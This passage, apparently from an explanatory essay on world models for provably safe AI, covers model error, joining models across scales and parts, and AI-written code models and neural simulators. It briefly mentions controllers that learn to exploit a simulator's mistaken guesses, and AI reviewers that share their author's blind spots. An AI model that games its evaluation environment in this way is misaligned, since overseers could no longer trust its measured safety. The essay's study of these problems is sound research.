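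Small errors in the *starting point* grow in the same way, which is called the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with that by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities. Frigg and colleagues argue that this doesn't help when the equation itself is wrong, because the probabilities are then wrong too, and anyone who bets on them can go broke. This is known as the hawkmoth effect, and they consider it a serious problem for detailed climate projections.

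Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that one pond shows little about climate models, and that the effect depends on what one wants to predict. Climate projections are mostly about averages over decades. The pond's long-run average is 0.5 under the model and about 0.4975 under the true rule, which supports their point. Winsberg and Goodwin seem right that the effect is no general reason to distrust models. But a safety proof is often about what happens at a particular moment, and the warning is fair for such claims.

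A world model can include the pond's true rule by allowing an error of 0.005 in either direction at every step. The range of possible values then roughly doubles with each step, so after about eight steps a proof can show almost nothing about the number of fish.

### How to review a world model

If several teams build rival world models of the same system, they should start from different data and different expertise, because extra teams add little when they all rely on the same sources. Their disagreements are the most useful result, since each one points to a testable assumption or to a range that the final model should include.

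The teams should also publish their predictions before anyone takes the measurements, as in the blind exercises on metal fracture and at the Forecast Hub, and have someone else score them. Some tests should use conditions unlike those the model is intended for. Oreskes and colleagues argue that success in varied conditions is important support for a model's basic ideas, and that failures show where it stops working. They were replying to a group working on Yucca Mountain that considered such tests a waste of resources.

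An adversarial auditor has the simpler task of finding something the real system does that the model forbids, as in conformance testing. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to show human auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

AI could do much of this searching, but it may miss the same problems as the field it learned from. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes an AI system that carries out climate analyses and reviews its own work. When asked to project global temperatures, the system read the literature on hot models and excluded every model with a sensitivity above 4.5°C before comparing any models with the data. That choice was defensible, but the system's results are therefore not an independent check on the screening.

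Reviewers also need to be independent of the developer. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation of a new flight-control system. US investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that the same sensor failure would set off. The US regulator had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees. An outside reviewer of a world model would need access to the model, the data behind it and the tests it failed. As Ammann notes, outsiders also need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them.

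For scientific models, such as those of climate, epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". The programme thesis doesn't define consistency, but a computer could check, for example, that a model's parts use the same units, that no water disappears between the ocean and the atmosphere, and that two modules don't assume different populations. These checks are useful, and AI could run them on models far too large for a person to read. But they can't replace $R \subseteq M$, the condition that the model allows everything the real system can do, because two modules can be consistent with each other and both leave out the same effect. Oreskes and colleagues warned in 1994 that consistency within a system, or between systems, implies nothing about how reliably it represents nature.

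## Can models of parts and scales be joined without losing the guarantee?

Separate teams write the parts of a power station's world model, such as the turbine, the cooling water and the control software, at scales from the crystals in a turbine blade to the whole site. A safety proof about the station then depends on joining these models in two ways. Coarse models must replace finer ones without leaving out any dangerous behaviour, and models of neighbouring parts must fit together so that the proofs about the parts combine into a proof about the whole.

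### From atoms to machines

Scientists get from models of atoms to models of machines mostly by averaging. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, each with its own speed. When $N$ independent contributions add up, the random variation in the total is only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its size. For the litre of air, that is less than one part in a hundred billion, so a model can use a single number, the pressure, in place of all the molecules.

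Averaging works best when the scales are well separated. A molecule in air collides billions of times a second, while the pressure in a pump changes over milliseconds or longer, so the molecules settle into a new average long before the pressure changes noticeably. Physicists call a theory that uses only the large-scale quantities an effective theory. It summarises the level below in a few numbers, which people usually measure. The equations for flowing water, for example, contain its density and viscosity but no molecules.

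Sometimes the scales don't separate. The load on a whole steel beam concentrates at the tip of a crack, where individual atomic bonds break. Engineers can run an atomic model near the tip and treat the rest of the beam as a continuous solid. At every step, the solid's model supplies the positions of the atoms at the boundary, and the atomic model returns the forces there. This join can create errors that neither model has by itself. The coarse side can't represent very short vibrations, so they bounce off the boundary and heat the atoms around the crack unless the programmers add something to absorb them. (Whole-cell simulations, which a later section covers, couple far more than two models.)

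### Does known physics underwrite the higher levels?

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants provably safe infrastructure, thinks these links are reliable. Omohundro cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws of particle physics and gravity account for everything in everyday life. Those laws hold up to energies of about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than ten electronvolts. Each branch of engineering has its own models, which experiments and theory tie back to physics. Engineers also know where their models apply, which is why they can build bridges that last for centuries.

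The physicist Steven Byrnes agrees about the physics. Each step from quantum theory to chemistry to fluid dynamics loses accuracy, but researchers know what they are leaving out and can do a finer calculation if in doubt. Byrnes expects that a computer with unlimited power would calculate the freezing point of water correctly from the known laws of physics alone.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, replies that the links between scales are local. Engineers make different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and rely mostly on measurements at the higher level. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze couldn't predict how it freezes under pressure, for instance into ice VII. Habryka adds that engineers overbuild to suppress the effects they can't model, and he expects formal verification to fail because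 of this gap.

Byrnes and Habryka disagree less than it seems. Byrnes defends only the claim about the unlimited computer, and thinks Habryka is probably right about formal verification. A safety proof needs a bound on the error at each link, and a derivation that nobody can carry out doesn't supply one. But Habryka's conclusion goes too far, because a proof doesn't have to start from atoms. The proof about the warehouse cart starts from a measured range of decelerations, and physics helps mainly with conditions outside the tested range, such as the wet floor that freezes.

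### What a coarse model has to preserve

The first section defined a sound abstraction as a coarse model that covers whatever the detailed one can do when both run on their own. A system that acts on the world also needs its model to be right about the results of its actions. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined this kind of match between causal models in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern refined the definition in 2019. In its simplest form, let $L_i(x)$ be the state that the detailed model reaches from $x$ after an intervention $i$. Let $\tau$ translate detailed states into coarse ones, and let $\omega$ do the same for interventions. The coarse model $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if

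$$\tau\bigl(L_i(x)\bigr) = H_{\omega(i)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr)$$

for every state $x$ and every permitted intervention $i$. Acting in detail and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then acting in the coarse model.

Total cholesterol is a standard example of failure. It is roughly the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which doesn't. One diet may raise LDL by ten units and another may raise HDL by ten. A coarse model that contains only the total can't distinguish the two diets, but they have different effects on the heart, so no single prediction can be right for both. The modeller can split the total into LDL and HDL, or have the coarse model return a range that covers both effects, which is safe but vague.

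The word "permitted" matters because a controller that acts in new ways can break an abstraction. For example, if people have only tried diets that raise both kinds together, the total may predict heart disease well until somebody invents a drug that raises only one.

When a coarse model does match a detailed one, a safety proof for the coarse model can also cover the detailed one. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a rule for this. The rule applies when running the detailed machine and then mapping its state to a coarse one gives the same result as mapping first and then running the coarse machine. If the coarse machine never leaves its safe states, the detailed machine never leaves the states that map to them. The two results must agree exactly, though, and in most scientific approximations they don't.

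### How errors add up

Suppose the coarse model is wrong by at most $d$ in each step, and one step of the model stretches the difference between two states by a factor of at most $L$ (the letter now stands for a number). Each step multiplies the old error by up to $L$ and adds up to $d$ of new error. After $n$ steps from a correct start, the error is at most

$$d\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = d\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

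With a step error of 0.001 and $L = 1.1$, the bound after 50 steps is about 1.16, more than a thousand times the error of one step. If $L = 1$, the errors add up to 0.05 over the same 50 steps. If $L = 0.9$, the bound never exceeds 0.01, however long the model runs.

A difference in level shrinks in a tank with a drain, because a fuller tank drains faster, but a difference in angle grows when a pole is balanced on end. Better modelling helps much less with the pole, because halving $d$ when $L = 1.1$ adds only about seven steps before the bound reaches 1.16. So it may be wiser to add a controller that brings $L$ below 1 than to refine the model.

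The bound covers the whole state, but a proof often needs less. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant. If the weight starts at rest 10 centimetres from the middle, we can prove that it never swings farther out than that. If the model has the stiffness slightly wrong, its predictions of the weight's position will soon be useless, but the 10-centimetre limit still holds as long as nothing adds energy to the real spring.

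### Two tanks and a pipe

Joining parts side by side raises a different problem, because few parts are safe in all surroundings. A tank, for example, is safe only if nobody fills it too fast. In 1985 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed what is now called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Together these form the part's interface, which is all we need to know about it when reasoning about its neighbours.

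Capucci and Myers write the conditions for one part as

$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

If the state $s$ is safe and the input $i$ meets the assumption $\alpha$, then the next state $u(s,i)$ is safe too. Whenever the state is safe, the output $v(s)$ meets the guarantee $\gamma$.

Suppose tank A holds at most 100 litres, and each second a fiftieth of its contents runs through a pipe into tank B. Assume that at most 2 litres a second flow into A. Even when full, A then loses 2 litres a second and gains at most 2, so it never overflows, and it never sends more than 2 litres a second into B. Tank B holds 80 litres, and each second an electric pump removes a fortieth of its contents. The same argument shows that B never overflows if its inflow is at most 2 litres a second. The proof for A guarantees the inflow limit that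 the proof for B assumes, so neither tank overflows. Whoever checks B needs only one number from A, its maximum outflow, and if a plumber replaces A, only the new tank needs a new proof.

If a second pump now sends half of B's outflow back to A, and the outside supply is limited to 1 litre a second, A is safe because B returns at most 1 litre a second. B returns no more than that because it is not overfull, and it is not overfull because A is not overfull. The delay in each tank keeps this argument from being circular. If both tanks are within their limits now, both outflows are within theirs, so both tanks will be within their limits a second later. By induction, they stay within their limits if they start there.

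The argument fails without the delay. Suppose the tanks are replaced with plain pipes that immediately pass on whatever enters them. Each pipe meets the guarantee "at most 2 litres a second out if at most 2 come in", but 5 litres a second could circulate forever without violating either guarantee, because more than 2 are entering each pipe. Capucci and Myers avoid this by letting a part's output depend only on its present state. Circular arguments also fail for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each tank is guaranteed to open its valve once the other has done so, both valves may stay shut.

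The same paper extends the method to stability. A stability certificate, or Lyapunov function, gives each state a number $\varphi$ that, like stored energy, is zero at the resting point and falls as the machine runs. Suppose $\varphi$ falls at a rate equal to its current value, apart from what the inputs add. A connection to other parts may add some back, say at a rate of $0.3\varphi$, which Capucci and Myers call the slack. Slacks add up, so three such connections leave $\varphi$ falling at a rate of only $0.1\varphi$. With a fourth, the certificate no longer proves stability, though the machine may still be stable. Capucci and Myers present the algebra and leave practical tools to future work.

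### A common grammar for models

The two tank models are easy to join because they are of the same kind. A model of a real system has to combine different kinds, with differential equations for the water, a program for the controller and probabilities for the weather. Category theory offers a common language for joining them. This branch of mathematics studies objects, the arrows between them, and what results from following several arrows in a row.

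A typical statement in this language is that two routes through a diagram lead to the same place. The definition of causal abstraction above has this form. Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, by the team behind the modelling tool CatColab, gives an example from airline records. Each flight links to a ticket directly, and also through a record of the outward or return journey. Both routes should end at the same ticket, and software can check that they do. The essay also argues for modelling languages that strictly limit what a model may contain but are easy to change when they no longer fit.

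The grammar needs more than one way of joining models. When a pipe connects two tanks at the same height, water can flow in either direction, depending on the levels, so neither tank is the input. Modellers handle this by letting both models share a variable. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, put both ways of joining into one framework. It is "double" because it describes both how interfaces connect parts into a larger system and how maps relate one system to another, such as a detailed model to a coarse one. When the connections and maps are compatible, a modeller can simplify each part separately and join the results to get a simplification of the whole. Libkind and Myers caution that one can't always work out everything a system does from the behaviour of its parts.

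Epidemic models are probably the best-known application. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. In a simple epidemic the places are *susceptible*, *infected* and *recovered*. The infection transition takes one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected ones. To add vaccination, a modeller draws a second net, in which people move from *susceptible* to *vaccinated*, and joins the two nets at the place they share. If $S$ people are susceptible and $I$ infected, the joined net gives

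$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I - \nu S,$$

with one term from each net, where $\beta$ and $\nu$ are the rates of infection and vaccination. In 2022 Sophie Libkind and colleagues built epidemic models this way in AlgebraicJulia, which Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) describes as a set of libraries that turn research in category theory into tools for scientists. They wanted to spare modellers from editing code all over a program whenever one component changed.

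Some guarantees automatically still hold after this kind of join. For example, if no transition in either net creates or destroys people, none in the joined net does. But a claim like "at most 500 people are ever infected at once" may not hold in the joined net, even if it holds in each net separately.

CatColab brings these methods to people who don't program. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) added a way to join Petri nets in March, and in June its *CatColab v0.6* (2026) let users join models through shared variables in every modelling language in the tool. In one demonstration, a user builds a food chain from two copies of a predator-and-prey diagram. The rabbit eats grass in one copy and is eaten by the fox in the other. The link to AlgebraicJulia's simulators is still a proof of concept.

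Joining models also requires combining their uncertainties. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a working language in which every unknown probability has a name. In one example, a robot tries to advance twice, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If each attempt has a separate name, the chance that both succeed is between 0.36 and 0.81. Choices with the same name share one unknown probability, which can rule out impossible worst cases like the 1.4 slippery stretches of floor described earlier. The names also ensure that joining two independent models in either order gives the same result, which the usual mathematics for sets of distributions doesn't guarantee.

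### ARIA's single substrate

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop a common "substrate" in which people can define and combine modelling languages, because Ammann argues that choosing any existing language would limit what they could model. The substrate should handle discrete and continuous change together, chance and nondeterminism, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and it should allow infinitely many states. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of most databases today.

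The plan has narrowed since the programme began. In November 2025, Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on John Baez's blog, reported that only a few of the theory teams were still on the main project. The remaining pieces were software for programming with categories, Libkind and Myers's theory, and example applications. A group that included Myers, Libkind and Capucci was to write a 300-page account of the whole by September 2026. ARIA lists the intended output as a single dissertation-length definition of the languages, and marks at least seven theory projects as closed and eleven as active.

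The programme and its researchers have so far published promising but separate pieces. Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs* extends Petri nets with chance, continuous change and tokens that carry data, and uses the extended nets to model an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a chip factory. Liell-Cock and Staton's language covers Knightian uncertainty, but only for finite choices. Neither provides what the other does, and the substrate was meant to combine them.

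### Interactions that nobody listed

All these methods assume, as Libkind and Myers state among their basic ideas, that a system interacts with its surroundings only through its interface. This is true by definition in mathematics, but parts in a building also interact by warming each other, shaking each other and drawing on the same power supply.

Suppose the two pumps in the tank example run off one weak circuit. When the second pump starts, the voltage drops and B's pump removes a quarter less water than its model predicts. If B contains 60 litres and 2 litres a second flow in, it overflows after about half a minute. The proof about A, the proof about B and the proof that joined them are all still correct, because neither interface includes voltage and so no step of the argument involves it.

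The problem is even worse for probabilities. Suppose each pump fails on a given day with an unknown probability of at most 1%. If a modeller gives the two failures separate names, the calculated chance that both fail that day is at most 1 in 10,000. But if power cuts that stop both pumps cause the failures, the real chance could be as high as 1 in 100. The language rejects a program that uses the same name twice along one path, because this could mean either one event or two events with the same unknown probability, and the modeller has to say which. It can't detect a shared cause, such as a power supply, that the modeller never thought of.

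In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner burst over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems so that it could survive the loss of one. The systems were separate on a diagram of the hydraulics, but their lines ran near each other through the tail. Fragments of the engine cut the lines of all three, and 112 people died.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI point out that the problem exists even between programs. A series of harmless-looking requests may trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. A proof about the program that sent them doesn't cover the server's code, and the interface describes only how the server is supposed to behave.

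Listing every interaction in a large system is impractical. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, and each pair might interact through heat, vibration, power or physical closeness. Joining proofs takes little work because it treats nearly all of these pairs as unconnected.

Engineers can still look for the important ones. Aircraft designers go through each compartment, list everything in it from every system, and ask what a fire or a burst pipe there would damage. A modeller could do the same for everything that shares a circuit or a room, and add the power supply to the model as a part with its own interface.

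Margins give some protection against what the search misses. If B's proof allows for a pump that is 25% too weak for any reason, B is safe on the bad circuit, but its permitted inflow falls from 2 litres a second to 1.5. Alternatively, giving each pump its own circuit makes the original interfaces true with respect to power.

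## Can AI build the model, as readable code or as a neural network?

Experts need months or even years to write a formal model of one large computer system, according to *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Models of power stations and warehouses will probably take as much work, so AI may have to do most of it. AI can produce a model in two forms. A code world model is a readable program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. Nobody can read its rules, because they are spread over millions or billions of numbers. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a learned simulator is at Level 1, while a code model could reach Level 3 if experts audited it in full.

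### Write, run, repair

Suppose a language model has to write a program for the warehouse cart from a short description and some recorded runs. Its first attempt handles cruising and braking but doesn't cover the case where the cart stops before the second is over. A test program replays the recordings. In one of them, the cart was 3.5 metres from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and braked at 2 m/s². The program predicts that after one second the cart is 3.5 metres from the wall and rolling backwards at 1 m/s. In the recording, it has stopped at 3.25 metres. The test program sends this counterexample back, and the language model adds the missing case. This repeats until the program reproduces every recording or the budget runs out.

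In WorldCoder, an early example from 2024, a language model writes Python code for the states, the effects of actions and the rewards, and a planner then runs that code without calling the language model again (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) added a tree search over alternative versions of the program. *PatchWorld* (2026) refines the repair step by grouping related failures and showing the language model up to 16 counterexamples at a time. A new version replaces the old one only if it also does better on a larger set of recordings, which stops patches that fix those examples but break something else.

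### What "verified" means in a small world

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works when someone can state the rules in words. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, turned the rules of three toy worlds into programs. The worlds were a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs, a shared orchard, and a queue of patients who get worse as they wait.

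The system accepts a program if it has the right form, runs safely in isolation, and keeps the declared invariants on a set of test cases. A second language model may also criticise it. These checks are far weaker than formal verification, and Schwoebel and colleagues say that passing them doesn't show the rules are right. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, all of them passed, though none was correct in every case.

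The 7-billion-parameter model did much better. Its programs matched hand-written reference programs exactly in all 24 test runs, each 20 steps long. When the same model predicted each next state directly, its errors compounded and it got none of the 24 runs right. In the software team's world, the program was also right on every test case with numbers ten times larger than usual. A neural network trained on 10,000 recorded steps got half the ordinary cases right and none of those with the larger numbers.

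The accuracy mattered for decisions. A planner that used the program scored 7.5, the same as one that used the true world. A planner that used the language model's own predictions scored 0, worse than acting at random (3.8).

But the language model had received the rules, while the neural network had to infer them. Given 1,000 recorded steps and no rules, the language model wrote programs that got only 43% of the test cases right, and a model with 30 billion parameters did no better. The recordings limited accuracy. In the software team's world, each step adds a number of bugs equal to the debt divided by some constant, rounded down, and random actions rarely build up enough debt to reveal the constant. Schwoebel and colleagues then listed 108 candidate rules and let an agent choose actions that would tell them apart. The agent found the right rule after about 11 steps on average, while random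 actions never identified it in two of the five cases.

Complexity was the other limit. The programs were right on every test case with four interacting rules, but on only 53% with eight and 15% with 16. Today's leading models are much larger and can surely handle more rules, but the paper doesn't measure how many.

Schwoebel and colleagues built these worlds mainly to produce training data. They trained language models on exactly labelled examples from 60 invented medical specialties and tested them on 20 new ones. The smallest model's diagnostic accuracy rose from 37% to 66%, while the largest model's rose from 78% to 81%, a gain within the noise. On puzzles written by people, training on 128 hidden rules gave 40% accuracy on new rules, compared with 6% when the training labels were wrong. A faulty world model can therefore also harm an AI trained in it, because the AI learns the faults.

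### Running, fitting and capturing the mechanism

A program can run without errors and still contradict the data. Even a program that fits all the data can get the mechanism wrong, and its predictions may then fail as soon as someone acts in a new way. A safety proof needs the mechanism to be right, but the repair loop mostly tests whether the program runs and fits the data.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a program can match all the recorded data and still be a poor model to plan with. In a small board game, a tiebreak rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A program without that rule can reproduce every recorded step of random play, and it is at least 98% accurate even on the positions a planner visits. But a player that plans with it scores only 40.4% against an opponent that uses the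 true rules, while an equal player would score about 49.5%.

For a rule that shows up in a fraction $r$ of test runs, Aguilar Martín multiplies the cost of not knowing it by the chance that $N$ independent runs all miss it:

$$\text{danger} = \text{cost} \times (1-r)^N.$$

With $r = 0.025$, there is about an 8% chance that the tiebreak never comes up in a hundred random games. If the cart meets an oil patch on one run in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded runs contain no oil patch. The formula optimistically assumes that the language model encodes every rule that comes up in its examples. Models from the GPT-5 family correctly wrote down the rules they were told, but never worked out the missing tiebreak from examples, no matter how many they were given.

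Choosing better tests helped more than adding data. In another game, a faulty program matched all 2,000 random play-throughs. The fault showed up when Aguilar Martín replaced one of them with a skilled player's play-through. For the cart, this means recording the runs a new controller would make, and completing the list of rules instead of relying on the AI to infer them.

### Formal models of real software

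Software is a convenient test for AI modellers because researchers can run the real system and record every step. In SysMoBench, a language model gets the source code of one of eleven systems. The simplest is a lock that keeps two parts of an operating system from using the same data at once. One of the hardest is Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several servers. The language model writes a formal model of the system in TLA+, a language that Amazon and Microsoft use to model software. Automated checks then test whether the formal model is valid TLA+, runs, reproduces recorded steps of the real system, and satisfies invariants written by experts.

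In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 modelled the lock perfectly, but its model of Etcd reproduced only 7.7% of the real system's actions. The other three language models failed before reaching that check. Newer language models do better, and SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports that their syntax is nearly perfect, but that they still average only about 46% on reproducing real steps and 41% on the invariants.

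The typical mistake is to model the textbook protocol instead of the actual code. In ZooKeeper, another system that coordinates servers, a server replaces a peer's old vote with its new one, but an AI-written model kept both. When a message arrives from a later election round, a real server updates its own round number and then handles the message, but the model ignored the message. In both cases the real step is missing from the model, so the condition $R \subseteq M$ fails and a proof about the model would not cover an ordinary election.

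Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, shows that comparison with the real system can be the only informative check. Four Claude models described the lock in JavaScript. All four descriptions were valid, ran, and satisfied the invariants, but they scored from 0% to 86% on the recorded steps where the lock changed state. The description that scored 0% never left its starting state, so it could not break an invariant. When Dubray asked for a simpler format, a single function from one state to the next, all four models reproduced every step.

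The simpler format was not enough for Etcd, where none of 20 first attempts passed every check. Claude Fable 5 came closest, with four of its five programs reproducing all 97 recorded steps. But they let a server mark entries as final before receiving them, if a message told it to. A comment in one program correctly noted that a properly working leader never sends such a message, but the invariant check did send one. The program had relied on an assumption about its surroundings, much like the connecting code in the verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied. After one round of feedback, four of Fable 5's five programs passed every check, while three of Claude Sonnet 4.6's five became much worse.

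Agents that can read the code, run tests and revise their work over many rounds do far better than models given a single attempt. SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent specialised in this task, gets full marks for real steps and invariants on the current SysMoBench tasks. *Specula* (2026) reports that the agent found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, all of which the researchers reproduced in the real code. These results suggest that the low averages above are temporary.

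Errors in the model matter less for finding bugs than for proving safety, though. If the model reports a bug that isn't real, the attempt to reproduce it fails and little is lost, but nobody gets a warning when the model leaves out a dangerous behaviour. The recordings don't solve this, because they cover only the code that happened to run. In one SysMoBench test, the recordings contained no example of one of the actions to be checked.

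### Programs that write scientific models

In September 2025, Google researchers presented a system that writes "empirical software", programs designed to score well on a measurable scientific task. A language model rewrites a program many times, and a tree search selects which versions to develop further. In a test on past data, 14 of the system's programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the US Forecast Hub's ensemble. The system also found 40 methods for combining measurements of single cells that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard.

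The search selects programs by how well they fit the data, so these results are little evidence that the programs capture the mechanism. A program can forecast next week's admissions from last week's without representing how people infect one another. Such a program couldn't be relied on to predict what happens if a city closes its schools, and a safety proof depends on that kind of prediction. Since the program is code, an epidemiologist can at least read it to check whether it represents transmission.

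### When the author and the reviewer are both AI

A second AI can review the first one's model, and this helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose the AI author gets 10% of the rules wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of those mistakes. If their errors are independent, 1% of the rules end up wrong. If half of the author's mistakes come from ambiguous wording that the reviewer misreads in the same way, and the reviewer misses 10% of the rest, 5.5% of the rules end up wrong.

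Schwoebel and colleagues found that a majority vote among 30 programs caught every error in their toy worlds, but they warn that the vote would fail if every program misread the same ambiguous rule. Dubray's results on Etcd suggest that this is a real danger. Four language models wrote the 20 programs, yet 12 to 14 of the programs failed on each of the hardest recorded steps, which concern votes in an election. All four models came from one company, but models from different companies also learn from many of the same textbooks.

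Recordings of the real system are a better test of the model because they don't come from those textbooks. Without recordings, people can check the written rules for ambiguity before any AI sees them, and give the reviewer different sources from the ones the author used.

### Networks that predict well for the wrong reasons

Nobody can write down rules for everything, but a simulator learned from recordings alone can predict how cloth folds or how a street scene changes. Such a simulator may predict well on average and still be dangerously wrong in some cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe a robot whose simulator loses track of an obstacle behind another object and then predicts a clear path. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data.

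A neural network can make almost perfect predictions without having learned the right mechanism. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. The search produced a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems, rather than Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. Such a network may be good enough for predicting eclipses, but there is no reason to trust its predictions about a spacecraft that fires its engine.

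Ziming Liu and colleagues qualified this result in 2026. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers and trained it on slightly noisy inputs, and it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Neural networks can therefore learn the mechanism under the right constraints. But the researchers already knew the law, so they could check whether the network had found it. Nobody has such an answer to check against for a warehouse floor or a crowd.

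### What a forecasting record can and can't earn

A good track record can also be a reason to trust a learned simulator. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the news agency AFP reported that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for that season's storms up to 6 September. The model had predicted the storms' tracks better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

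Forecasters can rely on the network without understanding it. They make a new forecast every six hours and can check each one against the actual weather within days, so they soon notice if the model gets worse. The forecasts also don't change the weather, so the model's record remains reliable even when people act on them.

The record supports claims about storms like those it contains. The Atlantic has about 14 named storms a year, so a ten-year record contains about 140. By the $3/n$ rule from conformance testing, 140 storms without a certain kind of failure show only that it happens in fewer than about 2% of storms. Safety proofs are often about accidents that should happen less than once in a million runs, which are too rare to have a record.

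In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 from the training data of another AI weather model. The network then badly underestimated Category 5 storms. When they removed these cyclones from only one ocean, it could still predict them there to some extent, because its training data included similar ones elsewhere. A network may thus be able to predict a familiar kind of danger in a new place, but it shouldn't be expected to extrapolate to a danger stronger than any in its training data.

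### Admitting a neural simulator as safety evidence

Developers of robots and self-driving cars increasingly test their controllers inside neural simulators that generate video. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that this reverses the usual situation, in which engineers test an unproven controller in a simulator they have validated. They propose five levels that a neural simulator should climb before its results count as evidence. (The levels are unrelated to the scale in the first section, and the cart examples are not theirs.)

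| Level | What the developers must show | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stable | The simulated warehouse looks like the real one |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different futures | The cart slows down after *brake* but not after *cruise* |
| L2 | Predictions match reality within declared conditions and for a limited time, and the simulator refuses other requests | Stopping distances are right on dry floors for up to ten seconds; a request about ice gets no answer |
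| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the controller | After a simulated crash, they can tell late braking from a wrong estimate of grip |
| L4 | Results within the declared conditions predict real results | Controllers that do well in the simulator also do well in the warehouse |

The central problem is what Oefinger and colleagues call the action-coverage gap. A driving simulator learns from recordings of people, who rarely swerve towards oncoming traffic. A new controller may do just that, and the simulator then has to guess. (The next section covers controllers that learn to exploit such guesses.)

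Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving simulators, Vista and Epona. The simulator with the more realistic video was worse at following the driver's actions, so realistic video is poor evidence that a simulator is suitable for evaluating a controller. The higher levels are still mostly a plan. L2 needs reliable ways to detect unfamiliar conditions, and no general ones exist yet. L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce.

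L4 is also too weak for a safety proof. Suppose three controllers crash on 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs, and on 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The simulated and real crash rates correlate perfectly, and the simulator ranks the controllers correctly, but it understates every risk tenfold. Developers who want to use the simulator's crash rates in a guarantee have to check that the rates themselves are accurate.

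### Code and networks compared

| | Code world model | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact where the rules are known and complete, but possibly far off if one is missing | Often the best choice where nobody can write the rules; errors grow over long predictions and in unfamiliar conditions |
| Auditability | Experts can read every line and programs can check it, though length makes this harder | People can inspect the predictions but not the rules |
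| Error bounds | The code can contain ranges for uncertain quantities, and a proof can cover them; measurements must justify the ranges | Mostly statistical, and valid for conditions like those in the data |
| Cost | Cheap to write and run, but expensive to compare with the real system | Needs a lot of data and training; running it may be much cheaper than a detailed physical simulation |

Writing code models is already very cheap. Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on language models for all the experiments in the paper. Checking a model against reality takes more work. Cheng and colleagues needed four days to add Etcd to SysMoBench, and most of the effort in adding a system goes into recording what the real software does. Recording the behavior of a physical system would take far longer.

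Code is the better starting point for safety proofs wherever people can state the rules. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that code gives the same result every time and allows formal verification. Verifiers can analyse small neural networks too, but not yet ones the size of a modern video model. Even a complete analysis of a network would not show whether its predictions are right.

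### Neural parts inside explicit models

A model can also combine readable code with a neural network. NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model that Google presented in 2024, solves the standard equations for large movements of air and uses a neural network for clouds and other processes too small for its grid. In *Code World Model* (2026), an AI agent keeps the state and rules of a virtual world in a program, and a video network only draws the pictures.

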